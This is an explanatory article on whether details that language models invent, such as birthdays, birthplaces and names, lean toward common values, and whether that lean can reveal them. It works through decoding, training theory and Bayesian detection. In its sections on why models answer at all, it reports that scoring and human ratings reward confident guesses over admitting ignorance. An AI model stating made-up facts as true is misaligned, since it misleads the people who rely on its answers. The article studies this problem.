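# Do Invented Details in AI Text Drift Toward Common Values, and Can That Reveal Them?

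## What counts as a fabricated detail and how typicality is measured

Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, sometimes make up names, dates, numbers and sources. These inventions usually look ordinary, and some recur, which raises the question of whether they tend toward common values and whether that tendency could help a reader or a program detect them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. On 11 May 2025, they told it to reply in day-month form only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

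The answers differ, as expected if the model had no date to return, but one of them is 1 January, a common placeholder on forms. Three draws are too few to show whether the model favours that date. If all 365 dates were equally likely, 1 January would appear at least once in three draws about 0.8% of the time, but Christmas Day or New Year's Eve would have looked just as suspicious. Testing for a preference would mean repeating the question hundreds of times and asking it about many people. Still, the case illustrates two behaviours that matter here. A model that lacks a fact may give different guesses, in which case asking again exposes them, or it may settle on one guess and repeat the same wrong answer.

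### How a model arrives at a value

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

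Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in the toy case it picks "all" every time. Random sampling picks each token in proportion to its probability, so it picks "all" in 44% of runs. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 59% and that of "that" falls to 2%. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 35% and 15%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

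The decoding setting matters a lot in studies of invented details. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday, and gives 1 January a probability of 0.05 and every other date much less. With sampling, 1 January appears in about one answer in twenty. With greedy decoding, it can appear in every answer about every such person, which makes a mild tendency look like a strong one. Greedy decoding does not even guarantee the most probable date, because it chooses one token at a time. If the fifteenth of each month had a probability of 0.01, the day "15" would total 0.12 and beat "01". The model would then output a date on the fifteenth, although 1 January was five times as probable as any of those dates.

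A model's fallback distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to possible answers when it lacks the fact. A default value is one with a large share of that distribution. Repeated sampling gives a rough estimate of the distribution's shape, while greedy decoding produces only one value and doesn't show how large its share is.

In practice, output can vary even with greedy decoding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services give varying output at temperature zero, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces differences in responses to factors such as batch size, GPU count and GPU version. Small variations between answers may therefore be unrelated to the fact in question.

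### What counts as fabrication

A fabricated detail is a specific name, date, number or source that a model states without support from its training data, its prompt or any text it has retrieved. An unsupported detail counts as fabricated even if it happens to be true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday and has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Counting only false details would miss very few fabricated birthdays, but it would miss a quarter of blind guesses on a question with four plausible answers.

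Support is hard to observe, though. Outside researchers can rarely search a model's training data, and *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) notes that too little was understood about models' inner workings to easily determine, in a systematic way, whether a model "knows" an answer. Most experiments therefore count wrong answers instead, including some that are not fabrications.

Some wrong answers come from failing to work something out. Lin and colleagues report that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish facts that follow from rules, such as arithmetic, from arbitrary facts that no rule can settle, such as what somebody had for lunch. They note that people often classify mistakes about rule-governed facts as reasoning or arithmetic errors instead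 of hallucinations, the field's loose term for confident false output. These mistakes can also vary from one attempt to the next. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3, even though the word was in the prompt. Varying answers therefore don't prove that a model lacked the information.

Misconceptions copied from training text are a bigger problem for a study of common values. When Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3, one of its answers was that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. They call such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely under the training text, and found that the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful on questions designed to elicit them. The training text does support these answers, but it is wrong. They are also common by definition, so anyone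 who finds that a model's wrong answers are more common than its right ones has to check that the sample is not full of popular myths.

A confabulation is a fabricated detail presented as fact, so a name invented for a novelist who asks for a spaceship pilot is not one. It becomes one if somebody puts it on a web page as the name of a real expert. Kalai and colleagues make an explicit exception for requested fiction when they argue that training should stop models from producing confident falsehoods. The exception matters because requests for fiction are the easiest way to make a model invent names. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the model also uses those names to fill gaps in its factual answers.

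Researchers use the word "confabulation" in conflicting senses. The broadest official definition is from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the word to "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", whatever the cause. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude misconceptions learned in training, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for an answer that stays wrong under every rephrasing, instruction and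 decoding setting tried, without the model ever expressing uncertainty.

An example from Farquhar and colleagues shows how the last two definitions differ. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named one variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes incorrectly named another. Farquhar and colleagues' definition makes the wrong answer a confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would call it a "semantic illusion" because the right answer can be recovered. (Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.) Definitions of "hallucination" vary too. Kim and colleagues audited papers from five major conferences with that word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

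Regenerating an answer may help distinguish invented details from stored falsehoods, but not when a model invents the same detail every time. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests that a chatbot's regenerated answers will vary widely in meaning if it is making things up, but will stay much the same if it is repeating false information stored in its weights. The three birthdays fit this well. But if a model has no date for a person and returns 1 January on every attempt, its answer looks like a stored falsehood even though nothing was stored. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers to one question differ in meaning, has the same gap, and Farquhar and colleagues say clearly that it does not help with systematically bad output. If defaults can help with detection at all, they would add the most in such cases.

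### Common compared with what

Typicality is how common a value is, measured against a stated reference. At least four references are in use, and people easily confuse them. How typical 1 January is as a birthday, for example, can depend on which reference is used.

- In the world, roughly one person in 365 has it.
- In the training text the date is presumably far more frequent than that, because laws, contracts and articles about the New Year all mention it. A count of birthdays alone would give a different figure from a count of all text.
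- In a model's answers to that type of question, its frequency is whatever comes out of asking for the birthdays of many obscure people and tallying the results.
- In the model's answers to one particular question, it is the share of 1 January among repeated answers about one person.

A list of known defaults uses counts of values across many people, and repeated sampling uses counts for one person. Both methods are convenient because they need no data about the world, but without that data neither can show that a value is more common among false answers than among true ones.

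The same name can be extremely rare by one reference and very common by another. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes "Elara Voss" as a name with no presence before language models, yet one that OpenAI's GPT models produce repeatedly when asked for a fictional expert. It is therefore about as rare as a name can be among real people, but a default in GPT output for that kind of request. "Elena Vasquez", which Anthropic's Claude models have favoured, is a less extreme case because real people have that name. A name's frequency in training text also changes over time. The paper relays a 2025 report of more than 62 Amazon books featuring Elara Voss, so training text that includes recent web pages will contain the name fairly often, mostly because earlier models produced it.

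Parts of an invented value can be common even when the whole value is not. One proposed origin for the name Elara Voss is a combination of two video-game characters' names, Elara Dorne and Lilian Voss. "Dr. Thorne" appears 204 times across 26 book descriptions in a collection of science-fiction data, but Google's Gemini models appear to produce the full name "Aris Thorne" more often than the surname's frequency would explain. A count of surnames would therefore show a different pattern from a count of full names.

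The difference is even sharper for titles. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and a Llama model gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". All three titles were wrong, as were the years, but "online algorithms" and "machine learning" are stock phrases of the field. Invented software package names can also combine familiar words into a name that nobody has registered. Such inventions have a count of zero as whole values in the world, so a drift toward common values could be detected only by counting their parts.

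An invented detail can also be made of common parts and still rarely repeat as a whole. If a title takes six choices of wording and the favourite at each step has a probability of one half, the title made of all six favourites appears in only 1.6% of samples. Repeated sampling would catch such an invention quite easily, but a list of default titles would be nearly useless. A full name takes only two such choices, a first name and a surname, so the favourite combination would appear in a quarter of samples.

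### Drift and detection

Fabricated details could drift toward common values, by one or more of these references, without becoming easier to tell from true ones, because true details are often common too. For example, a model that fills gaps with "Smith" has drifted toward a common surname, but most of the Smiths in its output may be real people it has named correctly.

Suppose a hypothetical program flags any detail on a list of common values, and that it flags 30% of fabricated details and 10% of true ones. The drift is real, since fabricated details land on the list three times as often. If 100 of 1,000 details are fabricated, the program flags 30 fabricated details and 90 true ones. The 90 are false positives, so only a quarter of the flags are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 are fabricated, the same program flags 150 fabricated details and 50 true ones, and three quarters of its flags are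 correct. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of details that are fabricated, which is 10% in the first case and 50% in the second.

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If we count fabricated details as wrong answers, the imaginary program has an AUROC of only 0.60 at both base rates, even though it flags fabricated details three times as often as true ones. The score is low because the program misses 70% of the fabricated details and can't distinguish them from the true details it doesn't flag. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on the base rate, but for the same reason it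 doesn't show how far a user can trust a flag.

Base rates vary widely between models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its o4-mini model answered 75% of questions wrongly and 24% correctly, and declined the remaining 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and 22% correctly, and declined 52%. If the imaginary program again flagged 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, about 90% of its flags on o4-mini would be correct, and about 78% on gpt-5-thinking-mini. Those percentages would be lower in most everyday uses, where right answers outnumber wrong ones. If only 2% of details were fabricated, about one flag in seventeen would be correct.

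## Theory of why a model without the fact falls back on common answers

A model that lacks a fact still gives some probability to every possible answer. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches it to predict the next token in a large body of text. The scoring rule for this stage favours giving each answer a probability close to how often that answer is correct in similar text. Later training and the decoding settings can then reduce that spread to a single answer.

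### The prediction that minimises training loss

Pretraining scores each prediction by its cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

Suppose the training text gives the birthplaces of thousands of obscure people, 50% of them born in London, 30% in Paris and 20% in Warsaw, and suppose the model cannot tell these people apart. It then has to use the same three probabilities, q₁, q₂ and q₃, for all of them, and its average loss is

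−0.5 ln q₁ − 0.3 ln q₂ − 0.2 ln q₃

Equal probabilities give an average loss of 1.10. Putting 0.9 on London and 0.05 on each of the others gives 1.55, because the loss is very large for the half of the people whose answer isn't London. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.03, the lowest possible average loss. We can show this by moving a tiny amount of probability from Paris to London. If London has probability q₁ and Paris has q₂, the move lowers the average loss at a rate of 0.5/q₁ and raises it at a rate of 0.3/q₂. At the minimum these rates must be equal, or another small move would lower the loss further. The same applies to Warsaw, so all three ratios of frequency to probability are equal. Since the frequencies and the probabilities each add up to one, every ratio must be one, which means each probability equals its frequency. The argument works for any number of answers.

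So the ideal fallback distribution matches how often each answer appears in the training text, which may contain more biographies of Londoners than London's share of births would suggest. These frequencies exclude people whose birthplaces the model has learned individually, since it doesn't use the fallback for them. The same logic applies to later training on example answers. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a "blind guess".

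Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on synthetic biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They compared its loss with the best loss possible for a model that knew only how common each value was. The model reached that level early and stayed there for a while before it began to learn about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the training data.

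The theory fits the next stage of training less well. Once the model began to learn individual facts, its loss on 16,000 people absent from the training data rose above the no-knowledge level. It was giving wrong values too much probability, although it remained less confident about these people than about those it had seen. The derivation doesn't rule this out, because it covers people in the training data whom the model cannot tell apart. Once the model can tell them apart, the training loss no longer directly controls what it predicts for a new name. The probabilities a trained model falls back on may therefore be more concentrated than the frequencies in its training text.

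### Cues in the prompt

A question usually contains some information about the answer even when the model doesn't know the person. In the example, suppose a fifth of the people have Polish-sounding names, and 80% of this group were born in Warsaw, 15% in London and 5% in Paris. The figures for everyone else are then about 59% for London, 36% for Paris and 5% for Warsaw. Using the name to choose between these two distributions lowers the model's average loss from 1.03 to 0.79, so training pushes the model to use it. Its most likely guess for an unknown person named Kowalski is then Warsaw, even though Warsaw is the least common of the three cities overall.

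"Common" in this theory therefore means common among similar cases. A single list of frequent birthplaces would include London but not the birthplace guessed for Kowalski. A tally of a model's wrong answers could also look varied just because the questions contained different cues.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, built this kind of cue into synthetic biographies. They linked surnames to attributes such as birth city, much as surnames ending in "-kov" suggest a Russian birthplace. Each person received the value linked to their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise a value drawn uniformly at random from all the possibilities. At ρ = 0.9, a model that minimises loss gives the linked value a probability slightly above 90% for an unknown person. That guess is usually right, but its probability is just as high when it is wrong, and resampling will mostly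 return the same value.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in existing models, including GPT-5. They asked each SimpleQA question ten times and measured how often the things named in the question and the answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The stronger this association, the more of the ten answers agreed, and they report that this held even when the answers were wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of inference in which frequent pairings in the training text can also outweigh evidence that the language model has in its prompt.

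### From a mild lean to a fixed answer

How often each answer appears also depends on the decoding settings. Sampling at a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If each city is a single token, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 change as follows.

| Decoding | London | Paris | Warsaw | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
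| Temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If London has even odds, sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the fallback distribution, and ten samples would all agree only about once in a thousand tries. Greedy decoding would return London every time, just as it turned the slightly higher probability of 1 January into a fixed answer.

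Greedy decoding also makes the model's guesses more accurate. If the true birthplaces follow the same 50, 30 and 20% split, the model would be right 50% of the time by always answering London and 38% of the time by sampling at temperature 1.

### Why a model answers at all

Kalai and Vempala give a separate, statistical reason why a model would generate a city's name instead of "I don't know." Their argument starts with facts that appear only once in the training data. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts each contain a fact found in no other post. If we removed one post at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining posts didn't contain its fact. A new post from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of containing a fact that none of the 1,000 posts had. This is called the Good–Turing estimate.

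The second ingredient is calibration, meaning that a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. In this idealised setting, a model that only repeated facts from its training data would produce no falsehoods, but it would give those facts a total probability of 100% when they make up only 80% of new text. To be calibrated, it has to spread roughly the other 20% over statements that are not in its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

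Kalai and Vempala's simplest version of the bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of n training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7/√n

The third term is tiny when there are vastly more ways to be wrong than right, and the last term is 0.007 for a million documents. A model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration, so the bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable. The bound also doesn't apply equally to every kind of detail. Most publications are mentioned several times, in citations, indexes and their authors' CVs, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent references. They suggest that limited model capacity may be one reason models invent them anyway.

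Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also show why pretraining encourages the kind of calibration their argument relies on. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the answers it rates as likely, a simple rescaling would lower its cross-entropy loss. Earlier experiments also fit the link with rarity. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about things that don't exist, cites several in which models fabricated more often about concepts that were rarer in their training data.

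Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Human raters may also discourage it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their ratings learn to produce plausible fabrications.

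As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that guesses London with a 50% chance of being right would then lose four points on average, so it should abstain.

Both arguments explain why a model guesses, but not which value it picks. Kalai and Vempala assume that, on average, all the statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true, or at least that none is much likelier than the rest. Kalai and colleagues assume that the right answer to each question was drawn with equal probability from all the possible answers. To show that their bound is nearly tight, they construct a model that also guesses evenly. Neither setting has a common value to drift toward. When some answers are likelier than others, though,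 a test that gives one point for a right answer rewards the most probable guess. Training a model to do well on such tests should therefore favour always saying London over sampling from the three cities, a consequence of the scoring argument that Kalai and colleagues don't draw.

### How human preferences can narrow the answers

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then on human judgements of which answers are better. A common method of this second kind fits a reward function to the judgements and trains the model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting distribution. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the judgements contain a typicality bias: people tend to prefer familiar text, even when it is no better. They write the reward for an answer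 y as

reward(y) = usefulness(y) + α ln p₀(y)

where p₀(y) is the probability of y under the pretrained model and α is the strength of the bias. They also include a noise term, left out here.

The next step uses a standard result, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Putting the biased reward into this formula gives

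new p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness(y)/β)

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. The power acts like a lower temperature built into the model. When α equals β, the power is 2, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 even at temperature 1. If a user then sets the temperature to 0.5, London's probability rises from 0.66 to 0.87.

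To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Answers to which a pretrained model assigned higher probability tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one pretrained model and 0.65 using another. This is good evidence that ratings favour typical text, but weaker evidence that the preference is purely a bias, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may also be more probable. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, not to the log-probability of the whole answer.

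They also measured how varied a model's poems were at successive stages of training, using Tülu 3, an open model family with published checkpoints. The pretrained model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Preference training roughly halved the remaining variety, as the theory predicts. But more than half of the original variety was lost before any preference data was used, so typicality bias in human preferences cannot explain that earlier loss.

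In contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. After preference training, the sampled answers all had the same meaning for between 40 and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test by Lin and colleagues. Checking repeated samples for disagreement would not flag any of those answers, even the wrong ones.

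*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing of answers to the training objective. Maximising average reward gives a model no reason to keep several equally good answers, and the penalty for moving away from the starting distribution only resists the narrowing. In simulations with very simple language models, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that with a weak penalty, 99.6% of outputs were valid but they had almost no variety. On these accounts, answers could narrow even if human raters had no preference for typical text.

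The typicality account can explain invented facts only if raters don't check them. Otherwise, they wouldn't rate London, Paris and Warsaw equally as one person's birthplace, because only one is right. It seems plausible that raters don't check facts about obscure people, but Zhang and colleagues' main experiments concern creative writing, simulated dialogue and questions with many right answers. For instance, when they asked models to name a US state, the models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. Yet when they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a list of states with probabilities, the averages over ten lists came close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text. The model had apparently kept the broader distribution even though its ordinary answers didn't show it.

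### Scatter, lean or collapse

The theory's predictions depend on the kind of detail and on how much later training has narrowed the answers. An obscure person's birthday should vary widely between attempts if the model has kept something like its pretraining distribution and the software samples at temperature 1, because no date has more than a small share of the probability. Birthplaces should also vary, but lean toward large cities or cities the name suggests. Later training doesn't always remove this variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's output more varied than the text it should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

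With enough narrowing, the answers collapse onto one value. If the fallback distribution was already skewed, this will be the common value. If it was nearly flat, a tiny lead can decide which value it is, and that value may be no more common in the world than the others. A forum post, *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, reports that Qwen3, an open-weight model, chose Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. Sharpening alone would have to be extreme to produce this from a nearly flat start. If Wednesday began at 16% and the other six days at 14% each, reaching 80% would take raising the probabilities to a power of about 24 and rescaling them, equivalent to a temperature of 0.04. Either Wednesday started with a much larger lead, or something other than uniform sharpening contributed.

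Training examples are one possible source of such a preference. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data used for one open model's later training. Such a default reflects what developers happened to include, so counts of names among real people would not predict it.

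A model can also answer consistently about each person without favoring any one answer across people. The overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues found might work this way if each unfamiliar name brings up a value stored for a similar name, although they leave open which of the people the model has learned about influence its predictions. The model would then name the same wrong city each time it was asked about one person, while a tally over many people might show no city standing out.

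## Theory of when a common value is evidence of fabrication

A value that a model often guesses is evidence of fabrication only if it is less common among true details. Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a form of the rule that uses odds, which here means the probability that a detail is fabricated divided by the probability that it isn't:

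odds after seeing the value = odds before × (share of fabricated details with the value ÷ share of true details with the value)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 makes fabrication more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

Suppose half of a group of obscure people were born in London, and a model guesses London for half of the people it knows nothing about. If the other cities also match, the fallback distribution equals the true-value distribution and every ratio is 1. A birthplace the model gives, however common, is then no evidence of whether the model made it up. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) gives the same limit for telling AI text from human text. With equal amounts of each, the best possible detector has an error rate of ½(1 − d), which is one half when d is 0. Here d is the total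 variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make one distribution match the other.

So only excess concentration helps reveal fabrication, meaning that the model guesses a value more often than it is true. A model that guesses in realistic proportions is harder to detect than one that always returns the same city, although it has no more information about the true answers.

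There is some evidence that later training produces this excess. In OpenAI's measurements, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls, yet it gave the right proportions when asked to describe the distribution. They also compared three open models with their pretrained versions on five such tasks. The average distance from the target was about 0.2 for the pretrained versions and 0.34 to 0.54 for the instruction-tuned ones.

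These results come from requests for random choices, so they don't show that factual guesses are equally concentrated. The concentration can also be avoided. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that sufficiently powerful models can generate fairly good random numbers if they use tools or work through a random-number algorithm step by step.

### Two birthday calculations

The figures in these two illustrations are invented. In both, a model fabricates 20% of the birthdays it states, so the odds that a birthday is fabricated are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, before we see the date.

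Suppose 200 of 1,000 birthdays are fabricated and 800 are true, and that 1 January makes up 5% of the fabricated ones and 1 in 365 of the true ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 × 365, or about 18. This raises the odds that a 1 January birthday is fabricated from 0.25 to about 4.6, which is a probability of 82%. About 10 fabricated birthdays and 2 true ones would fall on that date, so flagging it would usually be right but would miss about 190 of the 200 fabrications.

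Now suppose July makes up 12% of the fabricated birthdays and 8.5% of the true ones. The ratio is about 1.4, so a July birthday raises the odds of fabrication to 0.35 and the probability from 20% to only 26%. Among 1,000 birthdays, 24 fabricated ones and 68 true ones would fall in July, so most of the birthdays flagged for falling in July would be true.

Both rules have an AUROC of about 0.52, but the first rule's flags are rare and usually right, while the second's are frequent and usually wrong.

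The result also depends on the base rate of fabrication. If only 2% of birthdays were fabricated, the chance that a 1 January birthday was fabricated would fall from 82% to 27%.

A value's share of true details also limits how strongly it can suggest fabrication. The value can make up at most 100% of fabricated details, so its ratio can't exceed one divided by its share of true details. If half the people in a group were born in London, the ratio for London can't exceed 2, even if the model guesses London every time. The limit is about 12 for July and 365 for 1 January. The most useful defaults are therefore values that a model guesses often but that are seldom true.

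The true share of 1 January birthdays depends on whose birthdays they are. NPR's *Why So Many Immigrants Have Birthdays On Jan. 1* (2019) reports that 14% of refugees who came to the United States in 2009 listed that date, or about 11,000 of nearly 80,000. According to MinnPost's *Why so many Somali Americans celebrate their birthday Jan. 1* (2017), resettlement agencies often assigned estimated birth dates to refugees who had no records. A model that repeats such a date has support for it, even if the person was born on another day. If 1 January made up 14% of supported birthdays and still 5% of fabricated ones, the ratio would be 0.36, and seeing the date would lower the probability of fabrication from 20% to 8%. Among people born in the United States between 1994 and 2014, 1 January was the second least common of 366 birthdays, so the same 5% would give a ratio somewhat higher than 18.

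*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) raises a similar problem with artificial profiles of Koreans. How far the profiles differ from the real population depends on the date of the population statistics and on whom those statistics count, so the measured excess of a value can change even when the model's output stays the same.

### Values that are rare for their case

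A rare value can also be suspect if the model guesses it more often than it occurs in similar cases. In the earlier birthplace example, 80% of the people with Polish-sounding names were born in Warsaw, 15% in London and 5% in Paris. Suppose a model ignores the name and guesses from the overall split of 50% London, 30% Paris and 20% Warsaw. If 20% of the birthplaces it states for this group are fabricated, the results are as follows.

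| Birthplace | Share of fabricated | Share of true | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |
| London | 50% | 15% | 3.3 | 45% |
| Warsaw | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 6% |

Paris is the most suspect answer here, although it is the least common true birthplace for this group and not the model's most frequent guess. A program that looked only for common cities would rank the answers in the wrong order. If the model used the name correctly, all three ratios would be 1.

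Sharpening has the opposite effect. If the model uses the right distribution but exaggerates its peaks, common values become more suspect and rare ones less so. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 turned the overall split of 50, 30 and 20% into 66, 24 and 11%, which gives ratios of 1.3 for London, 0.8 for Paris and 0.5 for Warsaw. Under this theory, wrong answers therefore need not be more typical than right ones. In questions that Hu and colleagues asked about pairs of scientists, the wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of all questions, but in only 45 to 57% of those on which models hallucinated.

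### Testing a batch

Evidence too weak to judge one birthday can add up over many. An auditor might count the July birthdays in a large batch and ask whether there are more than chance would explain. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for the number of items needed:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is July's share if nothing is fabricated, and p₁ is its share in the suspect batch. In a one-sided test, which looks only for an excess, 1.645 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.842 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real excess.

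If every birthday in the batch is fabricated, p₀ is 0.085, p₁ is 0.12 and n is about 440. If only a fifth are fabricated, July's share of the batch is 0.8 × 8.5% + 0.2 × 12%, or 9.2%. The excess shrinks from 3.5 percentage points to 0.7, and n rises to about 10,000.

| Share of batch fabricated | July's share of batch | Birthdays needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 440 |
| 50% | 10.25% | 1,660 |
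| 20% | 9.2% | 10,060 |
| 10% | 8.85% | 39,700 |
| 5% | 8.675% | 158,000 |

Halving the fabricated share roughly quadruples the batch size needed to detect it. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar relationship for AI text, where the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the human and machine distributions. The paper concludes that detection is nearly always possible with enough samples. But its example is a social media account run by either a person or a bot, so all the posts come from one source, which makes detection easier than in a batch of birthdays that mixes true and fabricated dates.

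Auditors face the same problem when they look for invented figures in accounts by checking whether digits occur in their usual proportions. In *The Problem Of False Negative Results In The Use Of Digit Analysis*, Linville tested such methods on figures created by graduate students and found that they failed unless more than 10% of the data was suspicious.

Detecting fabrication takes far fewer items when the default is strong. If a fifth of the birthdays were fabricated and 5% of those fell on 1 January, a batch of 450 would contain about 5.5 birthdays on that date, compared with 1.2 if none were fabricated. Raising an alarm at four or more would detect the fabrication about 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

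The July test is also fragile because it assumes that 8.5% of birthdays fall in July. That is July's share of the days in a year, but real births aren't spread evenly. If 9.2% of the people in the batch really were born in July, a test on 10,060 birthdays would raise an alarm 80% of the time even if none of the birthdays were fabricated.

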